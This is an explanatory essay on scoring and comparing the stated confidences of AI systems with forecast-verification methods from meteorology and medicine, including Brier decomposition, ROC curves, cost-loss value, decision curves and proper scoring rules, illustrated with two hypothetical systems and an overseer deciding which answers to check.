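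A still has the better Brier score because of the uncertainty term. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide for weather forecasters, say that this term has nothing to do with forecast quality, because it describes only how variable the weather is. Forecasters of the same weather share the same uncertainty term, but AI systems answering the same questions don't, because the event each system forecasts is that its own answer is right. A's advantage in uncertainty is 0.042, slightly more than its whole advantage in the Brier score. Comparing Brier scores between systems can therefore amount to comparing their accuracy.

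### Skill scores

Meteorologists have a standard way to allow for easy and hard conditions, which is to compare a forecast with a simple reference forecast. The Brier skill score is

1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of the reference).

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and a forecast only as good as the reference scores 0. With the base rate as the reference, A's skill is 2.3% and B's is 3.0%, so B ranks higher even though A has the better Brier score. Recalibrating both systems would raise A's skill to 2.6% and B's to 7.3%.

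The adjustment matters most when errors are rare. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, giving every answer 99.9% confidence produces a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks excellent, but a skill score of 0. JWGFVR cautions that skill scores are unstable in small samples and need more data when events are rarer. They are also not strictly proper, so a forecaster may be able to improve the expected score slightly by reporting a probability they don't believe.

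An AI system's skill score can also rise when it makes more errors, if those errors are easy to recognize. If System A gave another 1,000 wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, its skill would rise from 2% to 32%, even though its accuracy would fall.

Skill also depends on the choice of reference. Siegert argues that the base rate is often too weak a reference when the data contain patterns anyone could exploit. In forecasts of European summer temperatures, replacing the long-run distribution with a forecast based on the previous summer cut the measured resolution by almost half (using a score for temperatures instead of yes-or-no events). Similarly, suppose a perfectly calibrated AI system answers 5,000 arithmetic questions at 95% confidence and 5,000 legal questions at 60%. Its skill against the overall base rate is about 18%, several times that of A or B. Its skill against the base rate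 for each subject is 0, because it gives right and wrong answers within a subject the same confidence.

### What recalibration can't repair

Zhu and Ebert say that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Relabelling A's 99% as 95% reduces its reliability term to 0 if future answers behave like past ones, but the same 100 wrong answers are still mixed in with the 1,900 right ones.

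For the overseer who loses 50 on a missed error, this correction reduces the total loss with A from 13,000 to 10,000, because she now checks the top group along with everything else. She would also lose 10,000 with no confidences at all, so A's corrected confidences don't help her. Recalibrating B changes none of her decisions, so her loss with B stays at 9,000.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves the general result that a forecast that is a function of another can't have more resolution than the original. A relabelling rule must treat all answers with the same confidence alike, so it can merge groups of answers but never split them. Merging loses resolution whenever the groups had different outcome frequencies. The result also holds if the relabelling adds random noise.

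Splitting a group requires new information. Suppose half of A's answers at 99% are short and half are long, and the short ones contain only 5 of the 100 errors. The overseer could then accept the 1,000 short answers and check the other 9,000. Counting each missed error as 50 checks, her total would be 9,000 + 5 × 50 = 9,250. Resolution would rise only slightly, from 0.0036 to 0.0040, but she would save the equivalent of 750 checks. Kull and Flach's four-part decomposition, described in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), includes "grouping loss", the loss from giving different cases the same confidence.

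Real forecasts can be hard to rank when one is better calibrated but has less resolution. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared daily forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 for Trinity College Dublin's. The Korean forecasts were better calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.007 compared with Dublin's 0.034, but they had less resolution, 0.035 compared with 0.052. Recalibration would lower Dublin's score to about 0.16 and leave the Korean one near 0.18. The Dublin forecasts are therefore the better choice for someone who can recalibrate them, and the Korean ones are probably better for someone who can't.

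Confidence signals from language models can also have similar calibration but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, the agreement among its answers and a signal from inside the network. Their expected calibration errors were statistically indistinguishable, between 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover different questions for each signal.

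*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a larger difference between stated confidence and a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had almost no reliability error and higher resolution, while stated confidence was overconfident and had low resolution. Recalibration could correct the overconfidence, but by Bröcker's result it could not increase the resolution.

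*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports some methods with low resolution and others with large reliability errors. A typed-decision model had a resolution of 0.029, less than half that of the best method, which adds a component to produce a confidence score. Some other methods had the next-best resolution but poor Brier scores because of large reliability errors, so they are better candidates for recalibration than the typed-decision model.

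### Sharpness and bluster

Sharpness, which is easy to confuse with resolution, measures how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can calculate it before knowing any outcomes. One measure is the average of p(1 − p), which is lower for sharper forecasts and equals the Brier score a system would get if its confidences were all accurate. A and B state the same confidences, so this average is 0.130 for both. Their resolutions are very different because resolution also depends on the outcomes.

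Anyone can produce sharp forecasts by overstating confidence. If System A gave every answer 100% confidence, its forecasts would be as sharp as possible but have no resolution. The overseer would accept every answer and lose 1,700 × 50 = 85,000. System A's Brier score would worsen from 0.138 to 0.170, which is also worse than the 0.141 it would get by always forecasting the base rate. Brier anticipated this tactic and wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it.

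Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They were responding to a weakness in a common check for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or wind speed. The check records where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution. Over many good forecasts, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on.

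Their simulation shows that passing this check proves little, because four forecasters, only one of them ideal, all pass it almost perfectly. On each of 10,000 occasions, the computer draws a number μ to represent the state of the atmosphere, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centered on μ. The ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts exactly that curve. The second ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes. The other two make deliberate errors that cancel out.

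The ideal forecaster and the long-run forecast differ in sharpness, which is how narrow their predicted ranges are. The ideal forecaster's central 90% range is about 3.3 units wide, while the long-run forecast needs about 4.7 units to cover the same share of outcomes. Both ranges are calibrated, but the narrower one is more useful because it locates the outcome more precisely.

For yes-or-no events, the principle relates directly to the Brier score. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the average of p(1 − p) equals uncertainty minus resolution, so for the same set of events, the sharper of two calibrated forecasts has more resolution. Without calibration, this relationship can fail, as it does for A and B.

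Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, considers this a serious limitation, since real forecasts are rarely perfectly calibrated. Pohle instead looks for low miscalibration and high resolution together, which also works for imperfect forecasts and can help explain why they fail. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, predictions of inflation and economic growth are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle finds no sign of miscalibration in them. They have lower resolution because the forecasters have much less information about the next quarter. Pohle's approach seems better than the original principle for judging AI systems, because an overseer can't assume that their confidences are calibrated.

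### Other scores and small samples

Siegert's three-forecast identity doesn't depend on squared error. One can score the issued, recalibrated and base-rate forecasts with any rule and take the same differences. Bröcker proves that for every strictly proper score, the true reliability and resolution terms can't be negative, and better reliability or higher resolution improves the score. The size of each term depends on the rule. The Korean solar forecasts looked well calibrated under the Brier score, but their reliability term is infinite under the log score because they gave zero probability to a flare or a quiet day that then occurred.

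*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) explains that the usual estimates of these terms overstate how good a forecast could become through recalibration. The recalibrated forecasts use frequencies from the same answers used to score them, so they partly fit chance variation in those answers.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, ten at each of ten confidence levels, and every answer has an 80% chance of being right. Its true resolution is 0. But by chance, some groups of ten will contain nine or ten right answers and others six or seven, so the estimated resolution will average 0.0144, which is more than System B's. If every answer has a different confidence, each group contains a single answer, so its frequency of right answers is 0 or 1. The recalibrated forecast is then perfect, and even random confidences appear to have the highest possible resolution.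 For Systems A and B, with 10,000 answers and two confidence levels each, the bias is about 0.00002 or less.

Grouping the confidences into bins reduces the problem but creates another. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score if forecasts within a bin differ. The decomposition then requires two more terms, one for the spread of forecasts within each bin and one for how well that spread tracks the outcomes. In 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the usual three terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins.

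*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses isotonic regression to choose bins automatically, assuming that the observed frequency should rise with confidence. Siegert's comparison suggests caution about relying on any single method. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the previous one, five bins gave a reliability term of 0.022, and a smooth curve gave 0.010. A published reliability or resolution figure means little without the sample size and recalibration method.

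### Discrimination and the ROC curve

Resolution depends on how often answers at each confidence level are right, while discrimination depends on how the confidences of right answers compare with those of wrong answers. The usual tool for measuring discrimination is the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic" or "relative operating characteristic"). As the minimum confidence for accepting an answer is gradually lowered, the curve plots the share of all right answers accepted against the share of all wrong answers accepted.

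With the acceptance threshold between 80% and 99%, System A's overseer accepts 1,900 of 8,300 right answers (22.9%) and 100 of 1,700 wrong ones (5.9%). System B's overseer accepts 26.1% of the right answers and 0.8% of the wrong ones. On a plot of these two rates, straight lines join each system's point to the corners where the overseer accepts nothing or everything.

The area under the curve summarizes discrimination in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A's area is 0.585 and B's is 0.626. Both are poor, mainly because most right and wrong answers share the same 80% confidence.

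The area under the ROC curve doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If A stated 81% or 99.999% instead of 99%, the area would still be 0.585. JWGFVR therefore treats the ROC curve as a measure of potential usefulness, meaning how useful a forecast might be after recalibration. An overseer who compares raw confidences with a fixed threshold won't necessarily get that usefulness.

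The area also differs from resolution in that it doesn't depend on the base rate. If half of A's answers were wrong, but its right and wrong answers kept their present mix of confidences, the area would not change. Resolution would rise from 0.0036 to 0.0147, because there would be more uncertainty to resolve. This makes the area convenient for comparing tests with different error rates, but it also means the area doesn't show how many errors an overseer would accept.

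Dimitriadis and colleagues warn against using the area as an overall measure of performance. They cite the statistician David Hand's argument that, for calibrated forecasts, the area implies a weighting of different error costs that depends on the forecasts themselves. Two systems would then be judged under different assumed costs, even if the same person used both.

Neither ROC area nor resolution measures whether a system separates its answers at the overseer's threshold. The system that gave 95% to arithmetic answers and 60% to legal ones is perfectly calibrated, and its resolution of 0.031 and ROC area of 0.75 are both much better than B's. But an overseer with a 2% threshold would have to check all 10,000 of its answers, at a cost of 10,000, because even the arithmetic answers are wrong 5% of the time. B costs her 9,000 because one group of its answers falls below her threshold.

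## What is a forecast worth to someone whose errors have unequal costs?

A forecast is worth what it saves the user compared with acting without it. Meteorologists estimate this with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. In this model, the user can protect against a bad event at a cost C, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if the event happens. An overseer who must either check or accept an AI system's answer faces the same choice, where the bad event is a wrong answer.

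### Measuring the saving

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, begins with plain yes-or-no forecasts. A user who protects after every "yes" and does nothing after every "no" can meet four outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of occasions | Expense |
|---|---|---|
| Hit ("yes", and the event happens) | a | C |
| False alarm ("yes", but it doesn't happen) | b | C |
| Miss ("no", but the event happens) | c | L |
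| Correct all-clear ("no", and it doesn't happen) | d | 0 |

The base rate o is the share of all occasions on which the event happens, so it equals a + c. The average expense depends on how the user decides:

| Way of deciding | Average expense |
|---|---|
| Always protect | C |
| Never protect | oL |
| Act on the base rate alone | the smaller of C and oL |
| Follow the forecasts | (a + b)C + cL |
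| Perfect foresight | oC |

A user who knows only the base rate can only work out whether it is cheaper to always protect or never protect. Even a user with perfect foresight has to pay for protection whenever the event is coming.

Relative economic value, V, is the saving from the forecasts as a share of the saving from perfect foresight:

V = (base-rate expense − forecast expense) / (base-rate expense − perfect-foresight expense)

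A perfect forecast has a value (V) of 1, and one that saves nothing compared with acting on the base rate has a V of 0. Palmer and Richardson advise users to ignore forecasts with a negative V and act on the base rate instead.

For an overseer who pays 1 for a check and loses 50 on a missed error, the cheaper policy without confidences is to check all 10,000 answers, at a cost of 10,000. With perfect foresight she would check only the wrong answers, which number 1,700 for System A and 2,420 for System B. Trusting the stated confidences costs her 13,000 with A and 9,000 with B, so

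V for A = (10,000 − 13,000) / (10,000 − 1,700) = −0.36,
V for B = (10,000 − 9,000) / (10,000 − 2,420) = 0.13.

B's confidences give her 13% of the saving she would get from knowing which answers are wrong. A's confidences leave her worse off than having none.

### Who benefits from a forecast

V depends on the user's C/L as well as the forecast. For a yes-or-no forecast, V peaks where C/L equals the base rate, o, and falls on either side. At the peak, C = oL, so always protecting costs the same on average as never protecting. A forecast can help most there because the base rate alone gives the user no reason to prefer either option.

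To see why the value falls on both sides, let H be the hit rate (the share of events that the forecasts catch) and F the false alarm rate (the share of non-events that get a "yes"). A user with C/L below the base rate would otherwise always protect. Forecasts help this user by making some of that protection unnecessary, but each miss costs an extra L − C. Working through the expenses gives

V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × o/(1 − o) × (L − C)/C.

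As protection gets cheaper relative to the loss, the last factor grows and misses eat up the saving. A user with C/L above the base rate would otherwise never protect, so the forecasts help by catching events and do harm through false alarms:

V = H − F × (1 − o)/o × C/(L − C).

Here the last factor grows as protection gets more expensive. At C/L = o, both formulas give V = H − F, which meteorologists call the Peirce skill score.

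The formulas also show that V is positive only for users whose C/L lies between the frequency of the event after a "no" and its frequency after a "yes". Outside that range, the best action is the same whatever the forecast. For example, if rain follows 60% of "yes" forecasts, someone with a C/L of 0.7 shouldn't pay for protection even after a "yes".

Richardson calculates the curve for ECMWF forecasts from the winter of 2001–02 that predicted, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. Users with ratios around 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect foresight from a single forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing.

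ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The share of them that predict rain serves as a probability, which each user can compare with their own C/L. When each user acted at the probability threshold that was best for them, all users gained more from the ensemble than from the single forecast, including many who had gained nothing from the single forecast.

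Choosing one threshold for everybody would have lost much of this value. Protecting at a 20% chance of rain suits someone with a ratio of 0.2, but a user with a much higher ratio would lose money by doing the same. An AI system that labels its answers only "sure" or "unsure" has the same problem, because its developer has already picked a threshold without knowing how bad each kind of error is for each overseer.

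### One rain forecast with two skill scores

Richardson was trying to explain why standard scores can give very different results for the same forecasts. For rain above 20 mm in a day, which happened on 2% of occasions, the ensemble had a Brier skill score of 0.06. Its ROC skill score, which is twice the area under the ROC curve minus 1, was 0.65. The forecasts look nearly useless by the first score and good by the second.

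Both scores are right, but they describe different users. The Brier skill score equals the share of possible savings that a group of users would achieve if their cost-loss ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Nine-tenths of that group have ratios above 0.1, but forecasts of such a rare event are valuable mainly to users with lower ratios. The ROC skill score is close to the peak of the value curve, which was about 0.6 for these forecasts. That peak applies to a user with a ratio near 0.02, for whom unprotected damage costs about fifty times as much as the precaution.

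Real users may be closer to the second description. Richardson collects the few cost-loss ratios that field studies had estimated:

| Decision | C/L |
|---|---|
| Protecting raisins as they dry | 0.03 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

These are only four kinds of decision, but all have low ratios. Richardson therefore suggests treating the Brier skill score as a rough lower limit on a forecast's value and the ROC skill score as an upper limit. These limits can work for a group of users weighted towards low ratios, but the forecast's value to an individual user can fall outside them. System A's ROC skill score is 2 × 0.585 − 1 = 0.17, yet its value to the overseer with a ratio of 0.02 is −0.36.

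Users with low cost-loss ratios also need finer probabilities. In Richardson's simulations, the Brier skill score improved little beyond 30 to 50 ensemble members. But for these users and an event with a 1% base rate, the forecast's value kept rising up to several hundred members, probably because an ensemble of 50 can't express any probability between 0 and 2%. Confidence based on repeated answers from a language model has the same problem. If the confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agree, it can't take any value between 90% and 100%, the range where an overseer with a 2% threshold needs precision.

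### AI weather models judged by value

Researchers have judged AI rain forecasts by economic value since at least 2021, when *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* compared several methods this way. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, which describes the AI model GenCast, explains that this measure is useful because people often prepare for extreme weather when its probability is still small, and the Brier score does not capture skill at those probabilities well.

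Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, measured the benefit of representing uncertainty in an AI weather model. They started with Aardvark Weather, which turns raw observations into a single forecast, and added random variation to two of its components to produce an ensemble of 49 forecasts. They tested both versions on events in the top or bottom tenth of the local climate record, such as unusual heat or cold. One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's peak value had fallen to 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the ensemble.

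The usual measures of accuracy can miss a difference in value between forecasts. At about 60 weather stations in West Africa, the typical temperature error of the ensemble's average was indistinguishable from that of the single forecast at most lead times. But for unusually warm temperatures one day ahead, the ensemble's peak value was 0.37, compared with 0.06 for the single forecast.

Part of this gap arises because the comparison treats a single forecast as a probability of either 0 or 1. Palmer and Richardson note that a forecaster can use a single forecast's past errors to attach probabilities to it, which raises its value, although ECMWF's ensemble was still better several days ahead. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares a detailed single forecast with an ensemble of 14 coarser ones that needed similar computing power. One day ahead, users whose loss was between two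 and five times the cost of protection did better with the single forecast. From three days ahead, all users did better with the ensemble.

Recent models have made forecasts useful further ahead. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *MW-Nowcast* that their AI model's forecasts of heavy rain in the United States still had value for a broad range of users four and six hours ahead, when the other methods' forecasts had almost none.

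Forecasts can still be of little use when the stakes are very high. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI models with ECMWF's ensemble. For extremes of rain, wind and upper-air pressure, all three provided little if any value to users with cost-loss ratios below 0.01. An overseer is in that range if a missed error costs more than a hundred times as much as a check.

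### What V measures in an AI system

The value of A's and B's confidences changes with the cost of a missed error. In this table a check always costs 1, and the overseer takes the stated confidences at face value:

| Loss from a missed error | C/L | Total cost, A | Total cost, B | V, A | V, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 13,000 | 9,000 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 8,400 | 0 | 0.21 |
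| 10 | 0.10 | 9,000 | 8,200 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 4.5 | 0.22 | 7,650 | 10,890 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6,800 | 9,680 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the overseer should check any answer with more than a 25% chance of error. Neither system's stated chance of error ever exceeds 20%, so she accepts every answer. She would do the same if she knew only how often each system is wrong, so the stated confidences don't change her decisions and V is 0 for both. Her costs are still 2,880 higher with B because it makes more errors.

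An overseer therefore can't use V to choose between AI systems, and needs to compare their total expense instead. V measures what the confidences add to one system, relative to knowing only that system's base rate of errors and to knowing its errors in advance.

A system with better confidences isn't necessarily the cheaper choice either. Suppose B's developer corrected its 80% confidences to 70%. At a loss of 4, the overseer would now check those 8,000 answers and accept the rest, which would cost 8,000 + 20 × 4 = 8,080. B's value would rise from 0 to 0.22 while A's stayed at 0, but A would still be cheaper, at 6,800.

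The row for a loss of 4.5 shows the effect of miscalibration near the threshold. B's answers at 80% confidence have a stated 20% chance of error, just below the threshold of 22%, so the overseer accepts them. But they are wrong 30% of the time, and she would have done better to check everything. The same correction would raise B's value from −0.12 to 0.25.

Some published curves don't show this kind of loss. Richardson assumes that each user has found their best threshold, so the ensemble curves show the value available after any necessary correction. Almeida and colleagues let users act on the probabilities as issued, which is the better test for an overseer who has no past results to use in correcting those probabilities.

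### Decision curve analysis

Medicine has its own version of the value curve, called decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with an invented study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. In the study, 10% of the men have a high-grade cancer that would benefit from early treatment, and the doctor must decide whom to biopsy.

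Instead of asking for C and L, the method asks how high the risk must be before a biopsy is worthwhile. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. Those are odds of 1 to 9, so this doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test or model at threshold t is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t),

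where n is the number of patients. One test in the example finds 40% of the high-grade cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 100 men, it finds 4 cancers and causes 9 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A biopsy for every man would find all 10 cancers but cause 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 0.

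A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. In a biopsy example, the plot stops at 20%, on the view that demanding a higher risk before accepting a biopsy would be unreasonable. A statistical model is the best option over most of that range, but below about 2% or 3%, biopsying everyone is better.

Like V, net benefit reflects calibration, which the ROC area ignores. Vickers and colleagues point out that if a model divided every risk by ten, a man with a 40% risk would be told 4% and decline the biopsy. Doctors face milder versions of this problem. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the method's statistics, describes two real models for prostate biopsies. The one with the larger ROC area (0.67 compared with 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither its larger ROC area nor its miscalibration is enough to decide which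 model to use.

The method can also account for the burden of making a prediction. If a doctor would run a perfect test on at most 50 patients to find one cancer, the burden of testing is 1/50, so the doctor subtracts 0.02 from the net benefit. An overseer could make a similar deduction when a language model has to be run ten times to get a confidence estimate.

Net benefit and V are the same measure on different scales. V is the forecast's net benefit minus that of the better default (treating everyone or no one), divided by the net benefit that perfect prediction would add to that default. Medical statisticians call this relative utility, and its formulas in *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* match the two given above for V.

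Applied to the two AI systems, however, net benefit can be misleading. At the 2% threshold, it looks like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Following the confidences | 0.147 | 0.229 |
| Checking everything | 0.153 | 0.227 |

Within each column, net benefit leads to the same choice as V, which is to ignore A's confidences and follow B's. But checking everything costs 10,000 with either system, and its net benefit is much higher for B because B has more errors to catch. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that net benefit equals the base rate minus a rescaled average cost of wrong decisions, so a system with a higher base rate of errors scores higher at the same average cost. This does no harm when two medical models predict the same patients' outcomes. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows that net benefit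 and a measure of misclassification cost then favor the same model at any given threshold.

### Do costs belong in the threshold or the probability?

The cost-loss model and decision curves both leave the probability unchanged and account for costs in the threshold. In *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, Yang and Bi instead adjust the probabilities themselves. They argue that underestimating a medical risk usually harms patients more than overestimating it, because it may delay treatment, so a calibration measure should penalize underestimates more.

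Their expected calibration cost works like ECE but multiplies each gap by one weight when the stated probability is too high and another when it is too low. In their example, a model sorts 100 patients into five groups by cancer risk. In one group of ten, the average stated risk is 45% but 60% have cancer. With a weight of 5 for underestimates and 1 for overestimates, that group's contribution rises from 0.015 to 0.075, and the total rises from the ECE of 0.0675 to 0.1275.

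Yang and Bi also propose a method, MetaCal, to reduce this cost. It trains 100 versions of a classifier on random resamples of the data, giving each patient 100 risk estimates. If underestimates are five times as costly as overestimates, it ranks each patient's estimates from lowest to highest and takes the one five-sixths of the way up. It then trains a final model to predict these raised estimates. With decision trees, MetaCal lowered the calibration cost on all five public datasets, including from 0.082 to 0.058 on breast cancer diagnoses. With random forests, which combine many trees, it lowered the cost on four datasets but more than doubled it on credit card defaults, from 0.060 to 0.125.

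Yang and Bi conclude that ordinary calibration can be worse than no calibration when costs are unequal. In their most striking result, isotonic regression raised the cost for decision trees on the credit card data from 0.010 to 0.450. But the experiment set aside separate data for tuning the other standard corrections and apparently not for isotonic regression, so some of that increase may come from overfitting rather than the unequal costs.

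These tests measured calibration cost, and Yang and Bi leave the effect on actual decisions to future research. The adjustment can make decisions worse for an overseer who uses a threshold, because it counts the costs twice, once in the probability and once in the threshold. Suppose a missed error costs 50 and a check costs 1, so she checks any answer with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. For one answer, the resampled models put that chance anywhere from 0 to 3%, spread evenly. The average is 1.5%, so accepting the answer costs 0.75 on average, less than a check, and she should accept it. But the adjusted estimate, five-sixths of the way up the range, is 2.5%, so she would check it.

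Expected calibration cost also ignores whether a gap crosses the overseer's threshold. Systems A and B both understate the chance of error wherever they are miscalibrated, so with a weight of 5 on underestimates, their expected calibration costs are five times their ECEs, 0.04 for A and 0.40 for B. Accounting for the direction of the gaps therefore doesn't help here, and A still looks ten times better.

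Yang and Bi's approach suits decisions in which harm grows with the size of the error. If a hospital reserves beds according to a predicted admission rate, and a missing bed costs five times as much as an empty one, it would be sensible to plan for the resampled estimate that ranks five-sixths of the way from lowest to highest. But that number is a decision about how many beds to reserve, and a hospital with different costs would need a different number from the same forecast. Raising the probability may also help if it feeds into software with a fixed threshold that nobody can change. Otherwise, for a choice between acting and not acting, the threshold should account for the costs, as Brom argues. The dispute also matters less as data accumulate, because the resampled estimates move closer together and the adjustment shrinks.

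### Limits of the cost-loss model

The simple model assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. Richardson shows that the same formulas hold for partial protection if L is the part of the loss that protection can prevent. If a check catches a share r of errors, the threshold becomes C/(rL). In a medical example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug has a 1% risk of a side effect as harmful as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking for patients whose heart attack risk is above 0.01/0.1 = 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%.

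V still works after this change, but it leaves out the losses that checking can't prevent. When checks miss one error in ten, the overseer with a stake of 50 loses the same amount with A as with B, yet V is −0.30 for A and 0.15 for B.

The model also assumes that users care only about their average expense. Richardson suspects that most people are averse to risk, so he replaces money with utility, a scale on which the best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A user's threshold is then the chance of suffering the loss that she considers just as bad as paying for protection with certainty. If an overseer's threshold is 0.5%, even though C/L is 2%, she would check every answer from both A and B, and V would be 0 for both. People who can't put a price on the loss can also find their threshold this way, as long as they can say which outcomes they prefer.

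Someone has to supply some form of threshold. Vickers and colleagues point out that if nobody knows whether a 40% risk is high enough to justify a biopsy, the prediction can't guide the decision. But a range is often enough. For example, System B is always better for an overseer whose loss lies between 5 and 100 checks. If the better system changes within the range, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* suggests averaging the cost over only the relevant thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

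Richardson's results also require the costs to stay the same over time. When they vary between answers, the overseer can still compare each answer's chance of error with that answer's cost-loss ratio. She can compare systems by adding up the costs and losses she would have had with each on past answers, but no single point on a value curve represents her varying cost-loss ratios.

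## Which error costs does each scoring rule assume?

Developers often can't compare systems by adding up the costs of their errors, because future users are unknown or have different costs. So they use general scores, such as the Brier score or the log score, and hope that a better score means lower costs for users. Each of these scores is a weighted average of users' costs, and its formula sets the weight for each kind of user.

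### Why honest confidences should score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if any other statement does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

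Absolute error, the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome, seems just as reasonable but isn't proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

which is a straight line in q, so the best statement is 0 or 1 unless p is exactly 0.5. A forecaster who believes 80% expects an error of 0.32 for saying so and only 0.20 for saying 100%. System A could cut its absolute error from 0.27 to 0.17 by stating 100% for every answer.

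Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, describe a general way to build a proper score from any decision. The user chooses the action that looks best given the stated probability, and the resulting cost is the forecaster's score. Reporting the probability the forecaster actually holds leads the user to the action with the lowest expected cost under that probability, so no other report can have a lower expected cost. The overseer's own cost is therefore a proper score, but it isn't strictly proper, because an overseer with a 2% threshold makes the same decision whether the stated confidence is 99% or 99.5%.

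### The weights behind the common scores

Let c be the threshold C/L. Measured as a share of L, and excluding costs that an overseer with perfect foresight would still incur, a needless check costs c and a missed error costs 1 − c. The overseer checks an answer when its stated chance of error, e, is above c.

Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showed that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these costs over all possible thresholds:

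score = ∫₀¹ w(c) × (cost to a user with threshold c) dc.

The nonnegative weight w(c) determines how much users with threshold c count. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so "average" is a loose term here. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, likewise describe every proper score as a mixture of misclassification costs specified by a weight function.

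For the Brier score, w(c) is 2 at every threshold. If an answer is wrong, the users who lose are those who accepted it because their threshold was at least e. Each loses 1 − c, which gives

∫ₑ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − e)².

If the answer is right, the users with thresholds below e paid for a needless check, which gives

∫₀ᵉ 2c dc = e².

These are the squared errors in the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the same calculation gives the log score, which is −ln e for a wrong answer and −ln(1 − e) for a right one.

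| Score | Weight w(c) | Users who count |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | All thresholds equally |
| Log score | 1/(c(1 − c)) | All, but most of all those near 0 and 1 |
| Error rate (one minus accuracy) | All at c = 0.5 | Only those for whom both errors are equally bad |

All three belong to one family, with weights proportional to c^(a−1) × (1 − c)^(b−1). Setting a and b to 0 gives the log score, setting them to 1 gives the Brier score, and raising both towards infinity gives the error rate. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* uses this Beta family to train classifiers when the costs are uncertain.

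*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, makes the cost of an error inversely proportional to how common the true class is. For an overseer deciding what to check, this sets the threshold for checking an output at the system's own error rate, which is 17% for System A and 24% for System B. Balanced accuracy therefore assumes different error costs for the two systems, even when the overseer is the same.

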